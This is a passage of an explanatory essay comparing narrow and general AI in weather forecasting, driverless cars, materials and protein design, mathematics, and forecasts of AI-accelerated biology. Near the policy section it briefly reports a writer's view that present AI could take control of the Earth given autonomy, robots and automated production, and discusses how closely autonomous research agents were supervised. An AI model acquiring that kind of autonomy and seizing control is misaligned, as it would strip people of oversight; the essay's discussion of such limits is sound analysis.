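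Newer systems produce an ensemble, a set of differing forecasts from which forecasters can read off probabilities. ECMWF's network adds random noise partway through its calculation so that each forecast comes out differently. In training it makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and a scoring rule compares them with the actual outcome, y. In a simple form, the rule is:

score = (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) / 2 − |x₁ − x₂| / 2

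Lower scores are better. If the temperature turns out to be 30°C, two forecasts of 28°C score 2, while forecasts of 28°C and 32°C score 0. Spreading the forecasts out therefore improves the average score when the weather is uncertain, but a wide spread worsens it when the weather is predictable, because both forecasts will sometimes be much too high or both be much too low.

ECMWF began running the AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one on 1 July 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), the AI ensemble is up to 20% more accurate on many measures, runs over ten times faster, and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Part of the energy saving comes from a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km. By a rough calculation, a physics model would need about 40 times less computing on the coarser grid, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere. The US weather agency NOAA introduced its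 own AI models in December 2025. One produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that the conventional model needs, according to CBS News' *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*. NOAA's energy comparison leaves out training. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told CBS that much of the AI models' skill comes from their training data, which was produced largely by the older physics models.

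The AI systems do worse than physics-based models on some variables. In a year of tests, ECMWF's AI ensemble beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature near the ground at every range up to 15 days, and on rainfall for about the first week, but did worse on wind near the ground. It also predicted traces of rain in deserts that stayed dry. An upgrade in May 2026 added forecasts of waves and snow cover, and ECMWF (2026) reports that its single-forecast AI model beats the physics model on both.

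Hurricanes are a harder test. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025, and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) evaluated them in *Forecast Verification Report*. Google DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official forecasts at predicting the paths of Atlantic storms up to three days ahead, and about as good at predicting their strength. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecasts of storm paths from two to five days ahead. The center's forecasters, who could consult the models, still did better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. But about three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica at Category 5, the DeepMind model gave the forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly, according to Freedman (2025), in *The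 best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to early September 2026, the DeepMind model was again about as accurate as the official forecasts of storm strength, but a weighted blend of several models did best. Other AI models predict strength less well. NOAA (2025) found that its own AI model improved forecasts of storm paths but made forecasts of strength somewhat worse, and the National Weather Service has since changed the model's training to correct this.

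### Record-breaking weather

People most need a forecast when the weather is worse than anything they have prepared for, but AI models trained on past weather can do badly then. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested several on cases from 2020 in which the weather at a particular place broke its 1979–2017 record for that month: about 163,000 for heat, 33,000 for cold and 53,000 for wind. The AI models were mostly better than ECMWF's physics-based forecast over the whole year, but worse on the records at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts underestimated the extremes by more when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

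But these were all single-forecast models, which aim at the average outcome. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average would fall short on days that researchers chose because they turned out to be extreme. To address a related objection, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases in which the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record, and the physics model still did better. Even so, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the ranking depends heavily on the scoring method. The physics model predicts records much more often, so it scores well when missed records count most, while AI models generally score better when false alarms count for more.

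Ensembles make for a fairer comparison, since both kinds of model then give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of heat in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind ensemble. A standard statistical correction closed that gap by lowering the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, but WeatherNext 2 still gave more accurate probabilities. Both kinds of ensemble did worse when checked against thermometers at weather stations, where the physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63% of records and the two AI ensembles tested missed 50% to 52%.

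Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year. These beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range. Their advantage grew as heat records became more extreme but shrank as wind records did. Both teams found that the rankings can depend on which dataset they treat as the true weather, and both covered only temperature or wind in a single year. AI ensembles now look better for record heat, but it is too early to say the same for storms and floods. Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours in April 2025. Both of ECMWF's ensembles warned early of a possible extreme but underestimated the rainfall, the AI ensemble by more. Its coarser grid is a likely reason.

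### Driverless cars

A driverless car takes in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Trained networks identify what is around the car and predict how other road users will move. The software then chooses a path and controls the steering and brakes. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week in such cars, but only in areas it has mapped. Remote staff can help when a car has difficulty.

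Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). These are the company's own figures, but a smaller study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found a similar reduction. Over 50 million miles in four cities, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, as ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports.

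Robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never mention to the police, so the institute's researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

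In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs describes two ways the comparison may favor Waymo. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars also tend to use slower streets, where crashes are usually less severe. Half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. These differences could explain some of the 81% reduction in injury crashes, but probably not all of it. Waymo's analysis covers too few miles to measure a reduction in deaths with any precision. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so at that rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance.

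Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had already done so after similar incidents in May, but the changes it made then did not solve the problem. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had also issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of which had no fix yet.

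Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so a safety record built up over years may not describe the cars now on the road. He thinks robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers to expand.

### Materials discovery

Better batteries, solar cells and catalysts often depend on new solid materials. Researchers train a neural network on a large collection of quantum-mechanical calculations to predict a crystal's energy from its elements and the arrangement of its atoms. They can then use the predicted energy to estimate whether the crystal is stable, because a crystal tends to break up into other compounds if that would lower its energy.

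In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. Software generated candidate crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network picked out those it predicted would be stable. The researchers then checked its choices with slower quantum calculations and added the results to the training data. They announced 2.2 million new structures and classed about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

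The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri were less impressed. They examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 entries contained scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, which rules out most practical uses. Many others were close variants of known materials. The calculations also give every atom a fixed place, whereas in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random, so a crystal that appears new may be a known one modeled without that randomness.

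The same problem affected A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its creators reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds with their atoms in a less orderly arrangement.

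Some later predictions have led to materials that researchers could test. In 2024, Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory narrowed 32 million candidates to a handful and made a solid battery electrolyte in which sodium replaces some of the lithium. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, proposes crystals with a chosen property. Given a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, it proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Chemists made the compound and measured 169 gigapascals. That is a respectable prediction, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the material matched one reported in 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data. AI has clearly made it easier to search for candidates, but the evidence that it finds useful new materials is much weaker than the evidence that it improves forecasts or makes driving safer.

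### Where narrow AI works well

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI is strongest where data is plentiful, feedback is quick, and answers are clearly right or wrong. His examples are coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. AlphaFold and ordinary city driving also fit, since in driving every trip produces more data and a crash is a clear failure. Even in these fields, AI tends to be weaker in situations that are rare in the data, such as record winds or a closed freeway.

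Materials discovery shows why the choice of measure matters. Researchers can calculate as many energies as they like, but they want a material that someone can make and use, and stability is only one of the requirements. Drug developers have the same difficulty with molecules that bind well to the wrong target.

Many of the problems that people most want solved do not meet Mukunda's conditions. He gives the example of cancer, where experiments on living systems take years. For slowing human ageing, a trial that waited to see whether people lived longer could take decades. A school can measure test scores within a year but may not learn for 20 years whether its teaching improved its pupils' lives. For preventing wars, there are few past cases to learn from, and nobody can rerun a crisis to see whether a different decision would have kept the peace. People also disagree about what would count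 as success in reducing poverty or reforming a government.

Some of these conditions can change with enough work. AI weather forecasting became possible because weather agencies had spent decades collecting observations and building the physics models that turned them into a consistent record. AlphaFold relied on structures that biologists had determined by experiment and shared publicly. A comparable record of how human bodies respond to treatments would probably make narrow AI much more useful in medicine, but someone would first have to run the trials and follow the patients.

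## What general models add to research today

AlphaFold and the AI weather models each do one job. Until recently, people nearly always decided what to use them for, ran the software and interpreted the output. General models now do a growing share of this work, and in a few areas they have begun to replace the narrow tools. Some of the benefits that people credit to narrow AI may therefore depend on general models too, so a rule that allowed only narrow systems could sacrifice more benefits than it seems to.

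### How a general model does research

A language model only produces text, so developers connect it to software that runs the commands it writes, such as search queries or code, and adds each result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another command based on that result. After thousands of these steps, it may have read the relevant papers, proposed a hypothesis or a design, written a program to test it, run a specialised model such as a structure predictor, and interpreted the output. It can also start copies of itself, give each one part of the work, and check what they return.

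In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, from early 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that these systems are powerful because they combine the superhuman speed and memory computers already had with the roughly human command of language and concepts that language models added. In his account, a person can master one or two complex subjects, while a general model can be an expert in all of them and read a whole scientific literature in minutes. Smith calls this superintelligence, though he accepts that people are still better at some things, so it falls short of the usual definition.

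### Claude running narrow tools

One of the most thorough tests of a general model in biology is Anthropic's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). It examined how much of a specialist's work an AI agent could do in designing binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target and can be a starting point for a drug. A human designer picks a site on the target, uses one program to generate shapes that might fit it and another to find amino-acid sequences that should fold into those shapes, then uses a structure predictor to choose which designs to make. Two general models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, did all of this for 16 targets.

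The models worked from about 16,000 words of instructions. Roughly a third was scientific guidance, and the rest covered tasks such as budgeting, delegating to other agents and checking results. People chose the targets and supplied a cloud computing account, with $10,000 for a 24-hour campaign on one target or $50,000 for a 48-hour campaign on 14 targets. Claude installed the open-source design programs, decided where each binder should attach, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. During the campaigns, people approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions, but they made no scientific decisions.

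Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. They received the sequences in shuffled order, without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them, and neither laboratory saw the other's data. Most targets had a known binder as a positive control, and some of the tests included an unrelated protein to catch designs that stick to anything. One target clumped and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs tested on the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. Among the designs that Claude had ranked first, 49% bound. The laboratories agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured.

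Results varied widely between targets. For TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound. For MBP, a bacterial protein, none of the 90 did, although the known binder worked. The structure predictors had scored these failed designs almost as highly as successful designs for other targets. On RBX1, the subject of a recent open design competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. This comparison somewhat favors Claude, because its reading list included the competition's results.

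Nobody ran a matched campaign with human experts, so the experiment can't show that Claude is better than them. Its rankings were also no better at picking out binders than the structure predictors' scores, which it had largely relied on. Claude seems to have contributed labour and know-how, while the narrow tools did most of the work of separating good designs from bad ones. The laboratories measured only binding, and a protein can bind to its target without changing what the target does.

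### GPT-6 designing proteins itself

In a more ambitious test, OpenAI examined whether a general model could do the narrow tools' work. The company had trained a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, in 2025. On 24 November 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code.

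In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins with the desired binding site marked on each. It wrote code to generate shapes for small proteins to bind there. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed amino-acid sequences for the shapes, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) lists the successes by target: 18 for IL-17A and 3 for IL-7Rα, both involved in immune signalling; 8 for VEGF-A, which stimulates blood vessel growth; 5 for PD-L1, which some cancers use to evade the immune system; and 1 for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells.

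GPT-6.2 had therefore designed only the shapes, while SolubleMPNN had produced the sequences. In another experiment, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the shapes and asked it for the sequences. The number of designs that bound ranged from 75 of 88 for the protein MDM2 to 8 of 59 for PD-1. For three unpublished shapes, 14 of 107 designs bound. GPT-6.2 also redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to grip their target, and 128 of 182 redesigns still bound, though this task is easier because the starting antibodies already worked.

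The unpublished shapes matter because a model might be repeating proteins from its training data. Across the sequence experiments, 123 designs bound, and 38 of these shared only 30% to 50% of their sequence with the original protein, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026). This is decent evidence against copying, but it is not conclusive because OpenAI has not disclosed the biological data it used in training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, Joy Jiao, who leads the company's life sciences research, called the work a proof of feasibility and said that key stages still need specialised systems.

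### Comparison with specialised systems

The obvious comparison is with RFdiffusion, a specialised program that turns random noise into protein shapes. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023) reports tests of 95 designs for each of five targets, of which 19% bound. OpenAI used three of the same targets (PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA), and GPT-6.2 had only nine successes across them.

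These percentages are not directly comparable because teams use different thresholds for success. The RFdiffusion team counted a design as a success only if it gave at least half the response of a known binder. Success rates also depend on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing them. RFdiffusion's success rate was roughly 100 times that of earlier campaigns on most of the same targets, and its developers credit about a tenfold gain to RFdiffusion and another tenfold to filtering with AlphaFold 2. OpenAI's filters included Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. Neither existed in 2023, so the difference in filters probably raised GPT-6.2's success rate.

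RFdiffusion is also no longer the best specialised system. Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas (2025), in *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, report success rates of 10% to 100%. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, used ESMFold2 to design binders for five targets, including PD-L1, and 36% to 88% of its small binders worked. With *BoltzGen*, another specialised system, its developers found at least one strong binder for 66% of nine unfamiliar targets, but this is the share of targets with a success rather than the share of designs that bound.

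| System | Who or what designed the shapes | Targets | Designs that bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFdiffusion, 2023 | Narrow AI | 5 | 19% |
| BindCraft, 2025 | Narrow AI | Several | 10–100% |
| ESMFold2, 2026 | Narrow AI | 5 | 36–88% (small binders) |
| Claude, 2026 | Narrow AI that Claude selected and ran | 15 | 27% |
| GPT-6.2, 2026 | GPT-6.2, with narrow AI for sequences and filtering | 5 | 11% |

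The last two rows are perhaps the most useful for judging what a general model adds. Both experiments included VEGF-A and IL-7Rα. Claude's campaigns produced 54 binders from 90 designs for VEGF-A and 49 from 90 for IL-7Rα, while GPT-6.2 produced 8 and 3. Onava tested an average of 64 GPT-6.2 designs per target. The laboratories and methods differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that in late 2026 a general model got better results by running narrow tools than by replacing them.

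That may not last. OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria in 43.7% of its attempts to build a protein around a given fragment, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. This was a computer test, and OpenAI had warned a year earlier, in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, that such tests often have limited value for protein models. General models are still far behind specialist models at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16, GPT-6.2 0.26 and the internal model 0.38, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that Martin Pačesa, who led the BindCraft paper, expects specialist models to keep their edge on most individual tasks.

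A researcher can give a general model a new task by changing the instructions. Users told the GPT-6 models where a binder should attach and how many coils it should contain, whereas a specialised program often needs new code or more training to accept a new kind of request. However, building both sorts of ability into one model can weaken its general ability. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a general language model to direct a specialised structure predictor, and the language model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4% to 70.3%.

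### Mathematics

General models have outperformed specialized systems most in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind used two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, general language models solved five out of six.

AI soon began to help with research problems too. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and between October 2025 and early 2026 AI helped to get about 100 of them marked as solved. Most of these results were modest, because the models had found existing solutions in the literature or combined known theorems. In at least two cases, though, a model produced an original proof with little human help.

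By the autumn, general models were solving problems that mathematicians cared about far more. According to a column in Townhall, a conservative news site, unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic resolved hundreds of open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions.

Mathematics suits AI because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Developers can therefore have a model attempt a huge number of proofs and train it on the ones that pass. The same check helps when the model tackles an open problem, because even if only one attempt in 10,000 works, the computer can pick out the valid proof. People mainly have to make sure that the formal statement matches what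 they meant to prove.

Failed attempts are harder to rule out in biology than in mathematics. Onava had to make 322 proteins to find 35 that bound, and learning whether a binder is a useful drug would take years of trials. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts would be useless for choosing which drug to test in patients. The mathematical results show that general models can produce ideas that experts had missed for decades, but not that they will solve medical problems at the same rate.

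### What a narrow-only rule would give up

If governments had allowed only narrow AI from 2025 onwards, much of 2026's mathematics would probably not exist. The proof of a hard theorem may need ideas from several distant fields, which gives an advantage to a system that knows all of them. The loss in protein design would be smaller, because the tools Claude used are free for anyone to use and a human expert could have run them. However, that would have taken days of skilled work, and many laboratories have no such expert.

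Generality may, however, be more valuable in other fields than in protein design, which is understood well enough for someone to write the procedure down in 16,000 words. Nobody can write such a protocol for working out why a disease starts, where a researcher has to decide what to ask as well as how to answer it. A general model should have a larger advantage on such questions, but its answers to them are also the hardest to check, and there is much less evidence that it does well.

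The line between narrow and general AI is also hard to enforce. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that a general OpenAI model from June 2026 could reproduce published biological AI tools and run protein-design workflows. Regulators would have to decide whether a narrow program written by a general model still counts as narrow AI.

Few people propose a rule that allows only narrow AI. FLI's Statement covers only superintelligence, and even Aguirre would allow quite general systems within guaranteed limits. On this reading, a general model that directs narrow tools under supervision is a better tool. Smith takes a similar position. He would bet that today's AI could take control of the Earth if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. He suggests restricting at least one of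 the three, which would leave general intelligence available for science.

Claude's protein campaigns fit this description only partly. People chose the goal, capped the budget, listed the websites that the agents could reach and decided whether to order the proteins. But in between, agents worked for up to two days without a person making any scientific decision, and nobody gave the guaranteed probability of failure that Aguirre asks for. The supervision was adequate mainly because the output was a list of sequences that did nothing until a laboratory made them. Similarly, a wrong proof does no harm before someone checks it. The second reading seems too generous to me if it covers every general model with any human involvement, but it describes these projects reasonably well, and they account for nearly all the research benefits measured so far.

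### Using present models against disease

If present models are this useful, companies could put more effort into using them and less into building stronger ones. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, proposed such a shift in Townhall in the autumn of 2026. He cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for users and the rest to develop more capable AI. Thayer wants each developer to commit at least 75% to serving businesses, researchers and the public. The outside evaluators who already work inside the companies would verify this, so the plan would need no new agency. He also wants the government's Genesis Mission, to which developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing, to aim at curing cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Mark Zuckerberg has argued for a similar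 shift in computing power, and Meta has pledged to make it.

The plan would slow the development of stronger AI without stopping it, and Thayer does not want it to stop. A company that now uses 60% of its computing power for development would have to cut that share to 25%, but once its total computing power had grown 2.4-fold, it would be using as much for development as before. The other 75% might not go to medicine, because any service to a business or consumer would count, including help with advertising. Directing computing power to work on disease would require a separate quota for medical research, and keeping AI at the level of present models would require a cap on training.

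Thayer's deadline for cancer depends on his suggestion that computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedical discovery. Claude's two-day campaigns suggest that this may be true for some steps. But the main Phase 3 results for rentosertib, whose target Insilico identified in 2019, are not due until nine months after Trump leaves office. More computing power could give researchers many more drug candidates by then, and perhaps better ones, but the candidates would still need to go through trials.

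## How superintelligence is expected to speed up biotechnology and other science

People who expect AI to cure most diseases within years are usually thinking of systems well beyond today's general models. They argue that how much is discovered in a field depends on how many researchers it has, how fast they work and how good they are. It takes decades to raise and educate a scientist, but a company can copy a trained model as many times as its computers allow, run the copies faster than humans can think, and replace them all when it has a better model. AI could therefore increase the number, speed and quality of researchers at the same time.

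The best-known account of what this might achieve is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is roughly full AGI in Aguirre's sense but may fall short of Aguirre's minimum for superintelligence, so some of the largest benefits that people associate with superintelligence may come from a forecast about something weaker.

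### A workforce that multiplies

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, puts the number of the world's working researchers at roughly ten million. A million AI copies running at ten times human speed would do about as much thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would allow the AI workforce to grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. Recursive self-improvement could speed up this growth further, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes, though shortages of computing power or data might slow it.

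More researchers do not produce proportionally more progress. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a kind of equation that is common in growth economics. A standard form is:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the rate of progress. The exponent β is above zero because people tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort.

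MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, its research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. Even if they have greatly overestimated AI progress, research effort could still grow 600-fold.

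But the equation covers only thinking, and research also needs experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To allow for the remaining difficulty, they raise the required increase in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That extra factor of ten is an assumption, and it would not be enough if part of the work takes a fixed time that more thinking cannot shorten.

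MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average, so there could be a century's worth in a decade even if medicine stood still, provided that fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. This supports their forecast for technology as a whole, but cures require progress in medicine, and they expect drug development to speed up less than fields that depend mostly on reasoning. So far they look right about the difference, since AI transformed mathematics much faster than it transformed medicine in 2026.

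### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up in biology

Amodei, who used to work in biology and neuroscience, pictures AI as a virtual biologist that does the whole job. It would choose the questions, invent new methods of measurement, and run experiments by controlling robots or by directing people, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. He thinks biologists underrate AI because they imagine a program that only analyses their data, which cannot help much if the data are poor.

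He then argues that very few major discoveries, about one a year by his estimate, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools that let scientists measure or change living things precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, he thinks the rest of biology and medicine would mostly follow.

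Amodei gives three reasons to think more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Finally, the projects were often small and poorly supported, so money was probably not the main constraint. He adds that many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on a lot of them at once.

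He concludes from this that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat experiments because they cannot work out everything by logic.

These reasons support some acceleration better than a tenfold one. Scientists who make one big discovery also attract money, equipment and talented students, which help them make another. The CRISPR example is also weaker than it looks. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but only in 2005 did several groups report that the stretches between them matched the DNA of viruses, an important clue that the repeats were part of an immune system. To see the match, they needed collections of genomes that barely existed in the 1980s. A cleverer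 biologist might have saved several years after 2005, but probably not most of the 25 years.

Amodei also cites AlphaFold as proof that AI can solve a biological problem that had gone unsolved for decades, though he notes that it is a narrow tool. But most of the problems on his list lack data comparable to the experimental protein structures that AlphaFold learned from.

### Is tenfold too low or too high?

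Some critics think Amodei greatly underestimates how much AI would speed up science. They object that he describes millions of AIs somewhat better than the best people, but then seems to hold them at that level for 5 to 10 years. If AI kept improving, biologists would soon have help from systems as far beyond a Nobel laureate as the laureate is beyond a beginner. Such systems might learn far more from each experiment, or design robots and instruments that made experiments much faster.

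Amodei considers this in a footnote. He expects AI to help build better AI but thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine, because other things will hold research back once intelligence is plentiful. He compares this to an air force that is short of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. He accepts that AI will eventually find ways around many of these limits, so he and his critics mainly disagree about how long it will take. His critics are right that he has no real argument for a factor of 10 rather than 20 or 50. But their own forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody has seen how a system far above human level does research.

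Other critics think Amodei expects too much from thinking. Niko McCarty of the biology publisher Asimov Press shares much of his hope but argues that many of the obstacles are physical rather than computational. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty explains that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, can take a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists often need an experiment to find out even simple things, such as whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*.

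Experiments also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice from a computer. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to find out that a project was failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. An AI system could have suggested hundreds of explanations, but a person or a very good robot would still have needed to spot the oily film in the dish.

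McCarty and Amodei list much the same obstacles but differ over what has to come first. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can be fully useful, whereas Amodei expects AI to invent those improvements. A virtual biologist could work on some of McCarty's own proposals. One is to replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in under ten. Another is to make synthetic DNA much cheaper, since its price has stopped falling after a 200-fold drop. McCarty's objections therefore give more reason to expect a slow start than to rule out a large acceleration later.

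### Cures, longer lives and rejuvenation

If biology advanced by a century in a decade, Amodei would expect medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and cure most genetic and mental illness. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make these predictions and that the details will probably be wrong.

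He supports the cancer forecast by noting that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. But at that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% reduction would take almost 150 years, so compressing 50 or even 100 years of the present trend into a shorter period would not be enough. He hopes that drugs that stop cancers very early and treatments tailored to each tumour's genes will make up the difference.

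In September 2026, Amodei again forecast cures for most major diseases, counting 5 to 10 years from the present. In 2024 he had counted from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought might come as early as 2026. Arrival in 2026 would have put the cures between about 2031 and 2036, the same dates as in the new forecast. He now gives calendar dates for a forecast that was previously conditional on powerful AI. The later essay adds a personal reason for urgency, his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years afterwards, but no new evidence about how fast medicine can advance.

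Amodei also expects the human lifespan to double, to about 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from around 40 to 75, so he thinks another doubling would fit the trend. He acknowledges that most of the earlier gain came from preventing premature deaths, especially in childhood. Another doubling would require slowing ageing itself. He points out that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles are evidence that an animal can live that long, but not that medicine can make it possible for a person. Even if a treatment worked, researchers might not know within ten years that it had doubled anyone's lifespan.

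Bostrom expects superintelligence to develop cures for all diseases and treatments that restore old people to "full youthful vigor", for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. He then supposes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there. When the yearly risk is constant, the average remaining lifespan in years is 1 divided by that risk, so a risk of 0.07% gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

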